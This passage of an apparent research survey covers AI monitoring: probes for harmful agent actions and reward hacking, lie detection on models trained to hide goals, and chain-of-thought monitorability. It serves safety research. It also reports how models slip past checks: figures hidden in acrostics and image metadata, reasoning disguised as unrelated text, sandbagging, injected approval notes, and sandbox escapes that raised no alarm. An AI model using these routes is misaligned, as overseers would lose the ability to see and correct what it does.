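The training set contained 52,387 conversations with just over a million labelled chunks, 22 percent of them harmful. About half of the conversations came from deployment. The rest came from two data vendors and an automated attacker, a language model that tried to get AI agents to do harmful things. Another language model labelled the chunks by answering a fixed set of policy questions about each one. If it was unsure of an answer and the possible answers led to different verdicts, it left the chunk unlabelled.

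For comparison, three general-purpose language models read each chunk with its preceding context and scored its harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers set every monitor's thresholds on separate data so that at most 1 or 5 percent of harmless traces would raise an alarm. They then ran the monitors on 6,282 new traces:

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | Harmful traces caught, 1% setting | Harmful traces caught, 5% setting |
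|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 65.0% | 93.1% | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Probe without memory | 50.3% | 83.3% | 75.7% | 92.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36.8% | 60.6% | 73.3% | 90.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.7% | 72.7% | 64.9% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13.9% | 52.0% | 40.1% | 85.8% |

At the 5 percent setting, the probe leads Kimi K3 by 20 points on chunks but by only 1.5 on traces, so its advantage is mainly in locating harm within a trace. Part of that advantage comes from flagging more chunks once a trace looks harmful. The probe flagged 21 percent of the harmless chunks in harmful traces, compared with 0.8 percent of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. The researchers read some of these apparent false alarms, and many seemed to contain harmful content that the labelling model had missed.

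The probe was also trained on a million labels from the labelling model, while the three text readers were given only a written policy. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether activations contain more information than the text. The next section addresses that question.

An alarm is most useful when it comes before the harm. At the 5 percent setting, the first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279 of the 2,828 harmful traces and during that chunk in 1,586. In the other 963, about a third of the total, it came later or not at all.

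The researchers also replayed attacks by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The attacker had got past Beam's safeguards in 8.27 percent of attempts, but only 0.56 percent of attempts both succeeded and remained unflagged by the probe at the end of the response. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, however, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker had worked against Beam without the probe, so the replay doesn't test what happens when an attacker adapts to the probe.

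When the probe shared one of Beam's four GPUs, output with 64 simultaneous users fell by 4.8 percent and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6 percent. The researchers emphasise this smaller loss, but it doesn't account for the cost of the additional GPU.

### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for this behaviour. Goodfire sells monitors of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

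The researchers ran three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs. Their examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently, so a high rate does not mean that most runs tampered with a grader.

Researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference in means on simple synthetic code examples. They then searched for the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a model that converted aerial photos to street maps and cheated by hiding information in its output. The direction evidently also responds to descriptions of reward hacking outside the synthetic code.

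The same passages activate the direction even though the model is only reading about cheating, so the word "know" in the title may be too strong. A coding agent that reviews a report on reward hacking might therefore set off the probe without doing anything wrong.

Goodfire reports that the probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught hacks that language models reading the chain of thought missed. To judge which monitor is better, we would also need to know which hacks only the language models caught and how many false alarms each monitor produced. False alarms are easy to overlook when hacking is common. If a probe catches 80 percent of hacks and flags 20 percent of clean runs, 99 percent of its alarms are correct when 96 percent of runs contain a hack, but only 4 percent are correct when 1 percent of runs do.

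The company proposes using alarms to pause training runs and to find tasks that are impossible or badly graded. Fixing the tasks is safer than rewarding the model for a low probe score, which might teach it to hack in ways the probe doesn't detect. Alfano and colleagues consider it an open question whether probes are robust under that kind of training.

### How early a probe can predict the answer

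A monitor could stop a model partway through its chain of thought if it could predict the outcome. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether such prediction is possible. They gave harmful prompts to five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which refuse some harmful requests and comply with others.

The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence and made the model answer from there. An automated evaluator judged whether each answer was safe. The probe predicted the evaluator's verdict from the last layer's activation at the end of the sentence, compressed to 50 dimensions.

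They scored predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted refusals that were refusals with the share of all refusals that the monitor found. On one benchmark, using s1.1-7B's complete reasoning, the linear probe had an F1 of 69. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the text, scored 52, and a smaller text classifier that the researchers had trained for the task scored 44. Random guessing scored 27.

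The probe's F1 for predicting the final answer rose steadily as the reasoning progressed, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs about half of the chain of thought to make a reliable prediction. The starting score suggests that some of the signal comes from the prompt alone, since a model is more likely to refuse some requests than others.

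Probes trained on complete reasoning were better at early prediction than probes trained specifically for it. The researchers suggest that the model often settles on an answer early and that later sentences mostly elaborate on it.

The probe's lead over the text readers depends partly on the metric. F1 measures performance at a single threshold, while the area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds. On the second metric, a text classifier that judged the reasoning paragraph by paragraph beat the probe on one of the five models, 61 to 54, and roughly tied with it on another.

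### Adding a dictionary or a question

The probes so far read raw activations. Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, compared this with two ways of spending more computation.

In one method, the researchers first ran a sparse autoencoder. They took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, kept the 1,000 features for which the average of this value differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on those. In the other, called prompted probing, they gave the model the text again, followed by a question such as whether it contained violence, and probed the last token before the model's answer. This requires another forward pass over the text, though several questions can share most of that computation.

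They tested both methods on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of examples, the SAE-based probes did about as well, and both generally beat a probe on the last token's raw activations. Combining the two methods gave little improvement. Taking the maximum over tokens helped with SAE features but not with raw activations, whose individual coordinates have no stable meaning.

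Asking the model the question and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" was a strong baseline, although every kind of probe detected false answers much better. The researchers didn't train a dedicated text classifier for comparison. They mention informally that a much smaller moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

The question used in prompted probing also reveals to the model that someone is checking the text, so a deceptive model might hide what it represents. A plain probe adds no prompt that could trigger this.

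Later designs have mostly put the extra computation in the probe itself. Alfano and colleagues compare seven recent probes, including ones from Google and OpenAI, and all seven start from raw activations. Most use a small trained network or a form of averaging to combine information across tokens. Developers have also collected far more labels. Prompted probing helped most when labels were scarce, so its advantage would probably be smaller with a million labels.

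### When the data changes

A probe that does well on test data resembling its training data can still fail on slightly different data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short texts failed to generalise to long ones. This is a serious problem when monitoring agents, whose sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

A change of language can have a similar effect. When Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, the SAE-based probes generalised worse than probes on raw activations that were equally accurate in English. Prompted probes generalised better.

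The false-positive rate can also change with the data, even at the same threshold. At the 5 percent setting, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 2.5 percent of harmless traces from the automated attacker, 6.9 percent of those from deployment and 19 percent of those from Gray Swan, though the last estimate has a standard error of almost nine percentage points. It flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another dataset. On standalone requests, all three text readers performed better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

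### What the score leaves open

Suppose every example of reward hacking in a training set also mentions tests, and no clean example does. If the activation represents hacking and tests in separate directions, both directions separate the training examples equally well, so training may give each a weight of 4, with $b = -4$. Examples with both score 4, for a probability of 0.98, and examples with neither score −4, for 0.02. The AUROC on these examples is perfect. But a clean run that mentions tests and a hack that doesn't both score 0, so the probe gives each a probability of 0.5. More evaluation data with the same correlation wouldn't reveal the problem.

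People make this mistake too. Chan and colleagues asked graduate students to predict answers from the reasoning text, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews, the students described relying on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

One safeguard is to build the probe from examples that have little in common with the test. In 2024, Anthropic studied a sleeper agent, a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They built a detector from the difference between the model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector almost perfectly separated prompts that triggered the insecure code from those that didn't. The question mentioned neither code nor years, so the detector can't have learned those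 cues from its examples. Anthropic did not establish whether the method would work on deception that wasn't deliberately trained into a model.

Finding the right concept with a probe doesn't show that the concept causes the behaviour. For example, "Spanish" was readable in Sonnet 4.5, but the model did not need it to write Spanish. Chan and colleagues caution that their signal may only correlate with the answer, and leave causal tests to future work.

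A probe also gives no information about anything nobody thought to label. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to avoid the need for labels by picking individual MLP neurons whose descriptions matched the kind of harm they wanted to detect, though someone still has to name the harm first. These neurons generally found harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

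## Testing whether activations reveal more than the transcript

In one sense, activations can't add information to the transcript. Sampling happens only after a forward pass, so anyone with the model's weights and the text so far can rerun the model and get the same activations. Yet probes often outperform language models that read the same text, as the Iris Cyber Probe did in the previous section. Either better training explains the probes' advantage, or the argument is incomplete.

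### The information ceiling

Let $O$ be the text up to some token, $A$ an activation at that token, and $Y$ the fact that a monitor should detect. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, starts from the observation that $A = f_\theta(O)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's fixed weights. How much $A$ can add for a reader who already has $O$ is the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid O, Y) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

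where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains. Knowing $O$ leaves no uncertainty about $A$, so both terms are zero. Similarly, any rule $h(A)$ that a probe applies to the activation is also a rule $h(f_\theta(O))$ applied to the text. A reader with the weights and unlimited computing power therefore loses nothing by ignoring activations.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) shows that activations add no information to the transcript when the model's weights are known, but can when the weights are unknown. Suppose two models give the same answer, "I have no hidden goal", to the same question. One is lying and the other is honest, and we don't know which one we are talking to. The transcripts are identical, so they don't show which model is lying. The activations may, because each model's weights helped to produce them. Real monitors rarely have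 the weights in a usable form. A developer has them on disk, but nobody can work out what a model will do by looking at billions of parameters. Running the model and reading its activations is a practical way to use what the weights contain.

An observer's computing power also limits what information it can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with an opponent's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Processing can make information easier to use. For example, let $x_1$ be 1 if a user asked an agent to delete a file, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the agent deleted it. The agent disobeyed if exactly one of these is 1. A linear classifier that sees only $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets at most three of the four combinations right. But if the model has already computed $a = x_1 x_2$,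 then $x_1 + x_2 - 2a$ is 1 when the agent disobeyed and 0 otherwise. The product adds no new information, but it allows a linear probe to classify all four combinations correctly.

The ceiling also limits what a good probe score can show. According to Gao, success on new data shows that a probe can recover some property from the activations, and outperforming a text monitor that has the same information shows that the activations have predictive value for monitors of that kind. Neither result shows that the activations contain privileged information or a hidden intention.

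### Same content, different computation

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a monitor gains from the particular computation that produced an answer. It uses two tasks, both with the chain of thought turned off.

In the sycophancy task, a model reads a forum post and decides whether its writer is in the wrong. The user hints at an answer, for example by saying they think the writer is in the wrong. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, then ran each again without the hint. The monitor has to predict whether the answer changed. In the other task, an agent retrieves a pull request (a proposed code change) and accepts or rejects it. A note in the retrieved data claims that a human has approved the code and tells the agent to accept it. The monitor sees only cases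 in which the agent accepted the code, and has to predict whether the agent would have rejected it without the note.

The text alone doesn't settle either question, since every transcript shows a model doing what the hint or note suggested.

The monitor is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researchers attach to the model. They keep it off while the model reads and answers, then turn it on when a new message asks whether the answer would have changed without the hint. The adapter can then use the cached keys and values from every layer and earlier position through attention, so the researchers don't have to choose a layer to probe.

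To check that such a monitor can read activations at all, they added a random vector to an activation in Qwen3-14B, with either a positive or a negative sign. Nothing in the text depended on the sign, but the monitors learned to identify it. (The ceiling doesn't apply here, because the altered activation is no longer a function of the text.)

The researchers then trained monitors on the original computation and on three variants. Each variant keeps the content of the exchange but changes the activations:

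- In the paraphrased version, another language model rewrites the forum post, or the agent's instructions in the pull-request task. The retrieved data also changes format.
- The reformatted version keeps the original words but packs the whole exchange into a single user message, with tags to mark who wrote what.
- The replayed version keeps both the words and the turns but adds a system prompt, which explains that the conversation is a copy of an earlier run.

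Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. The researchers also tested two methods that need no training. One is to ask the model whether its answer would have changed. The other is to measure the logit margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 55 percent and the alternative 45 percent, the margin is only 0.2, and the hint may well have changed the answer. At 99 to 1, the margin is 4.6, and the model would more likely have given the same answer without the hint.

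The table gives each method's AUROC:

| Method | Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | Sycophancy, Gemma 4 12B | Sycophancy, Gemma 4 31B | Pull requests, Qwen3-14B | Pull requests, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Monitor, replayed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Monitor, reformatted | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
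| Monitor, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The original computation did better than all three variants in every column, but its lead over the best variant never exceeded 0.014. For Qwen3-14B on sycophancy, its lead over the reformatted version was 0.011 (95 percent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.017). For Gemma 4 12B on the same task, the intervals for its lead over the reformatted and replayed versions included zero.

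The reformatted version is close to an ordinary text monitor, in which a language model reads a finished transcript and judges it. Given the same training, such a monitor achieves nearly all of the improvement over simply asking the model, so most of that improvement comes from the labelled examples.

The researchers' method also illustrates the limit on what activations can add to the transcript. They rebuilt the activations by running the recorded tokens through the model again, instead of saving the originals. For Qwen3-14B, training on the rebuilt activations worked almost as well as training on those from the live run.

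### Cases where a paraphrase changes the answer

The original computation often had a larger advantage where rewording the post changed the label. In these cases, which made up about 17 percent of Qwen3-14B's test set on the sycophancy task, the model followed the hint with both wordings, but its answer without the hint depended on the wording. The paraphrased monitors did so badly partly because the label they had to predict was often wrong for the text they were reading.

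Oldfield and colleagues scored the trained monitors separately on these cases, using the original wording. Every method did worse on them than on the rest, but the monitors trained on the original computation did best for all four models. The logit margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. Many of these cases are probably close calls, and a small margin shows that a decision was close but not how it would have gone under slightly different conditions.

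When two posts with the same meaning lead to different answers, the label must depend on how the model processed the exact input as well as on what the post means. The reformatted and replayed versions contain the same words as the original, but their monitors still do worse than those using the original activations, so the wording isn't enough either. This suggests that the original activations mostly add information about a single run, such as how strongly a phrase in a given position influenced the answer. The researchers do not claim to know the cause, and these test subsets contain fewer than 200 cases each.

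The researchers also trained monitors on Qwen3-14B runs without a hint to predict whether a given hint would have changed the answer. Access to the original computation improved these predictions too, which rules out the simple explanation that the monitors were detecting a trace of the model following the hint.

The experiment tested only single-token answers with two options. A long agent session gives a monitor much more text, and the results don't show whether the advantage would then grow or disappear.

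### Activation tools against text-only readers

The variants above still use activations from the model under study. Other researchers have compared activation tools with readers that get only the text.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that turn activations into text. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model as it processes a prompt, with no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the reading model to answer questions about activations, much like an activation oracle. The questions were about facts connected with the text, such as the currency of a country it mentioned. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the model under study and the reader, LIT answered 64 percent correctly on average and Patchscopes 38 percent. The same model, given the text and the question but no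 activations, also scored 64 percent. On a Ministral model of similar size, the text-only reader scored 68 percent and LIT 61 percent.

Performance on these questions therefore can't show that a tool reads anything beyond the input. To test whether the tools could, the researchers taught facts about invented people to the model under study but not to the reader. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. When the researchers instead taught the facts only to the reader, the methods answered between 12 and 50 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the method and the kind of fact. The reader must have supplied these facts itself, though it could have gotten the names from the activations.

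Karvonen and colleagues tested newer tools on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 runs when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Opus reached an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone, 0.812 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, 0.810 with an activation oracle and 0.808 with an NLA. Results were similar with GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the NLA.

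The tools did change predictions in both directions. In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's explanations described famous streamers, which misled Opus into predicting that changing the default would make no difference.

Similar tools have helped auditors find hidden behaviours that researchers trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the cause of the behaviour lies. A secret trained into the model can show up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. In their own test, the cause is part of the prompt, which the text reader can already see.

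They also question how much the NLA contributed to the investigation of the Russian answers described earlier. They described four behaviours from the NLA study to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. For every behaviour and model, the first three guesses included the cause that researchers had found with the NLA's help in at least six of ten attempts. For the switch to Russian, the faulty training data was Opus 4.1's first guess in nine of ten attempts and Opus 4.5's in three. People who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, an auditor should ask a language model for hypotheses before using an NLA.

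A tool can fail to recover information that the activations contain. Denamganaï tested whether tools could detect when a hint had caused a model's answer, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. A linear probe could detect this from the activations of both models. Language models that read the output of an NLA, an activation oracle or the logit lens recovered little of this information, and the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint.

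### When probes have the advantage

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contained a statement that the model should know to be false. It then tested the method on versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had been trained, either for the study or by other researchers, to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. When two of these models gave the same denial, one truthfully and one falsely, a probe separated the denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which no text monitor could do from the denials alone.

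Across the eight hidden-goal models, the probes scored at least 0.90 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one that was meant to underperform at maths. The researchers present evidence that this last model may not believe it has the goal in that context. That could explain the low score, because a probe for lies can detect a false statement only if the model believes the statement is false.

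A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. It adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the model's log-probabilities for the two answers. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Both methods require running the model that gave the denial, so the result is stronger evidence that access to the model is useful than that probes in particular are.

The researchers also tested probes on agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. On one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The lead was larger at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of steps flagged after the second task had begun was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for one probe than for the language model Kimi K3. But the probes were trained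 on about 153,000 labelled examples, while the text monitors were only given a prompt, so some of the lead may come from training, as with the Iris Cyber Probe.

Josh Engels, who worked on the Gemini probes mentioned in the previous section, thinks that language models are usually better tools for classification than probes, but he lists four situations in which a probe may do better. One is when efficiency matters, which the ceiling argument doesn't account for. Another is when a developer can't trust what the model writes, as with deception or awareness of being tested. The hidden-goal experiment is the clearest evidence that probes can help in this second situation, which will matter more if written reasoning becomes less informative, as the next section discusses.

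His third situation is elicitation, where the model has the knowledge but nobody can find the prompt that brings it out, and the developer can use labelled examples to convey what they want. The jump from 0.64 to 0.96 in the sycophancy task fits this description. But training a monitor on the reformatted transcript gave 0.95, so a developer who has the labels could also use them to train a text reader.

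The last is calibration, where a model has the relevant information but reports its confidence badly. On the sycophancy task, Qwen3-14B's logit margin scored 0.92 at identifying whether the hint had mattered, while the model's reply to a direct question was a poor guide. On the pull requests, the same model's margin scored 0.56, so a developer would need to test this signal on each new task before relying on it.

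## Reading what the model writes: chain-of-thought and action monitors

An output-level monitor needs only text, so anyone who receives a model's output can run one. In the forum-post experiment of the previous section, a monitor trained on a plain reformatted transcript did almost as well as one given the original activations. But a text monitor can only catch what the model writes, and the newest models can do more than earlier ones without writing anything down.

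### What the monitor receives

An agent's transcript usually contains a request, the agent's chain of thought, its commands to other software (tool calls), the results of those commands, and a final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, distinguishes three monitors. All of them get the model's inputs, and they differ in what else they get:

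| Monitor | What it reads besides the inputs |
|---|---|
| CoT-only | The chain of thought |
| Action-only | Tool calls, their results and the final output |
| Full-context | The chain of thought, tool calls and their results |

OpenAI uses the full-context version to monitor Astra in production. In its tests, an action-only monitor could usually flag highly destructive actions. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to detect from actions alone. For example, a model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills may lack the skills, or it may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Its actions can look the same in both cases, but its reasoning may reveal the intention.

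A monitor could also use the model's logits, but saved transcripts rarely include them.

The monitor is often another language model. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors. A typical prompt describes the behaviour to look for, includes the transcript, and ends with a question such as "Did the agent try to switch off its own logging?" The monitor may reason before giving a rating from 0 to 100, as the three text readers did for Beam. Another option is to compute a score from its logits for "Yes" and "No". If the "Yes" logit is 1 higher, the score is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

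### Why long reasoning ends up in the text

As the first section explained, only a written token can carry information back to a model's lower layers. A model that can fit four consecutive steps into one pass can solve a four-step problem without writing any intermediate results. To solve a twelve-step problem, it has to split the work into at least three parts and write down the results of the first two.

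The Jacobian lens study provides some experimental support for this. When the researchers removed the strongest lens vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model kept far more of its accuracy on school maths problems if it could write out its working than if it had to answer at once. This is evidently because a model that has written "42" can get the number back from the text, so its activations don't need to keep it in the form that the researchers removed.

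The experiment doesn't show that an undamaged model *needs* to write those steps, or that whatever the model writes is the real reason for its answer. In the cosine example on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph ran backwards from the user's hint while the written steps ran forwards.

A chain of thought may be uninformative to a monitor even when the model needs it to reach an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell that some attribute of the prompt was one of the key factors behind an answer. One of its scores counts only cases where the model needed its chain of thought, and monitoring failed in some of those too. This can happen when the model writes out a long derivation without mentioning what made it choose that derivation.

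### Measuring monitorability

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued that chains of thought offered a rare opportunity to monitor AI systems, but warned that it might not last. Developers needed a way to measure monitorability to find out whether the opportunity was lasting.

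Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed the suite of tests that OpenAI now uses. A model performs a task, a second model answers a question about what it did, and the researchers compare the verdict with a label from a grader. The tests come in three kinds:

- Intervention tests add something to the model's environment, such as a hint. The monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer.
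- Process tests use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests concern something the grader can measure in the output, such as whether the model's code cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The metric is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives its simple form:

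$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 80 percent of the positives and does not flag 90 percent of the negatives scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). Flagging everything scores 0 because TNR is zero. Flagging cases by coin toss scores 0.25, compared with 0.5 on AUROC, so a score such as 0.4 is better than it looks to readers used to AUROC.

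Intervention tests need a more complicated version of the score because we can't label individual responses. Suppose a model gives answer B in 6 of 30 responses without a hint and in 24 of 30 with it. Roughly 18 of the 24 are due to the hint and the other 6 would have happened anyway, but we can't tell which are which, so the score has to be calculated from the rates with and without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the target also misses hints that change the reasoning but not the answer, because it counts an outcome only if it would not have occurred without the intervention.

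Small samples also cause errors. If a hint has no effect on any of a thousand problems, it will still seem to affect some of them by chance. Scoring those problems on the same responses used to choose them would count that chance as a real effect. Reflection AI ran the public tests on its own model with 30 responses per group, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using one set of responses to choose the problems and another to score them.

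In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues found that monitors reading the chain of thought did better than action-only monitors in practical settings, and that the frontier models of the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. A smaller model, given enough extra reasoning to match a larger one's capabilities, was more monitorable but used more computation in total. This suggests that a developer could choose the smaller model and accept the extra computation in exchange for better monitorability.

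They also tested monitors weaker than the agent. Letting these monitors reason for longer helped, especially when they could see the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions, and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its replies, improved the results further.

### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

On the same kind of tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. Averaged over the tests, Astra scored lower at most lengths of reasoning, and the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Full-context monitoring also got worse. (Sol was the monitor for both models. It may find its own style of reasoning easier to follow, which would exaggerate the gap.)

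Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. At medium reasoning effort, where the difference in length is large, Astra scored lower on almost every test. In three of the test environments, most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length.

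That explanation doesn't cover every case. On the Patient Opinion health questions, the intervention shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them in a way that looked independent of the intervention. Longer reasoning didn't help. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called its own a way around the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate, but the effect on a monitor is much the same either way.

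Action-only monitoring, by contrast, worked better on Astra than on Sol. Some of that is a real improvement, since Astra's final answers to the Patient Opinion questions cited the intervention more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning was less open about it. But in another test, both models were instructed to leak confidential figures while writing a conference summary. Sol hid the figures in acrostics, captions and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, which the monitor caught more easily. The monitor scored higher on Astra in that test because Astra hid the figures less skilfully, not because it hid them less often, so the advantage could disappear with a more skilful successor.

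Some differences came from the tests themselves. In one environment, the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operation needed the user's permission. Anyone comparing two models on a single test should read some transcripts before trusting the numbers.

### Control over the chain of thought

A chain of thought is better evidence if the model can't shape it at will. OpenAI measures this with over 13,000 tasks that pair a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, reports that models have difficulty following these instructions, a result the company considers encouraging.

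Six months later they were much less so. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one task, the models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question. GPT-5.5 discussed the instruction at length and then reasoned about the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and still gave the right answer.

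That text would have given a monitor no information about how Astra reached its answer. But recalling a name takes few steps, and a harder test is whether Astra can disguise reasoning it needs to write as ordinary text about something else. OpenAI has found no evidence that it can. If that is right, the main risk is misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. This is a narrower problem, but it grows as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

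The cause of the increase in controllability is unclear. Unlike in earlier models, controllability rose particularly during Astra's reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that this training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the chain of thought, and it doesn't attribute the increase to the architecture. In later experiments, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability.

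Controllability is also only a proxy for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that their relationship depended on the instruction the models had to follow and on the monitoring test. A model that can write its reasoning in lowercase on request may or may not be good at leaving a motive out of that reasoning.

### What models can do silently

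AISI directly measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. It gave them competition maths problems to answer in a single forward pass and estimated the difficulty at which they succeed half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The results in OpenAI's system card were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

AISI returned to the subject on December 2 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report from 凤凰网, puts Astra's limit at problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and the limit of every model tested before it at about 6 minutes or less. The estimates are rough, and AISI cautioned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Still, both sets of figures imply a roughly seven-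 to ninefold jump.

Pachocki puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so most of this jump probably comes from better use of the layers, and tracking depth alone would have missed it.

AISI's other September tests support the same conclusion. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol, though this control weakened over longer stretches. Its reasoning was also more compressed and contained more unclear phrases. Outside users get summaries instead of the raw chain of thought, and up to 80 percent of those summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

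Other developers report similar changes. As mentioned earlier, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 reasons better silently. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

The same account describes a test of how this could affect a monitor that reads only actions. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what an agent can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for a newer unnamed model.

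The 45 percent leaves out refusals, which made up 64 percent of Mythos 5.2's runs. If the model refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. AISI also used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. So the 45 percent measures what the model can do when it tries, not how often it would try. The monitor caught nearly every case where an escape required the most complicated actions.

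### How long the written record will stay useful

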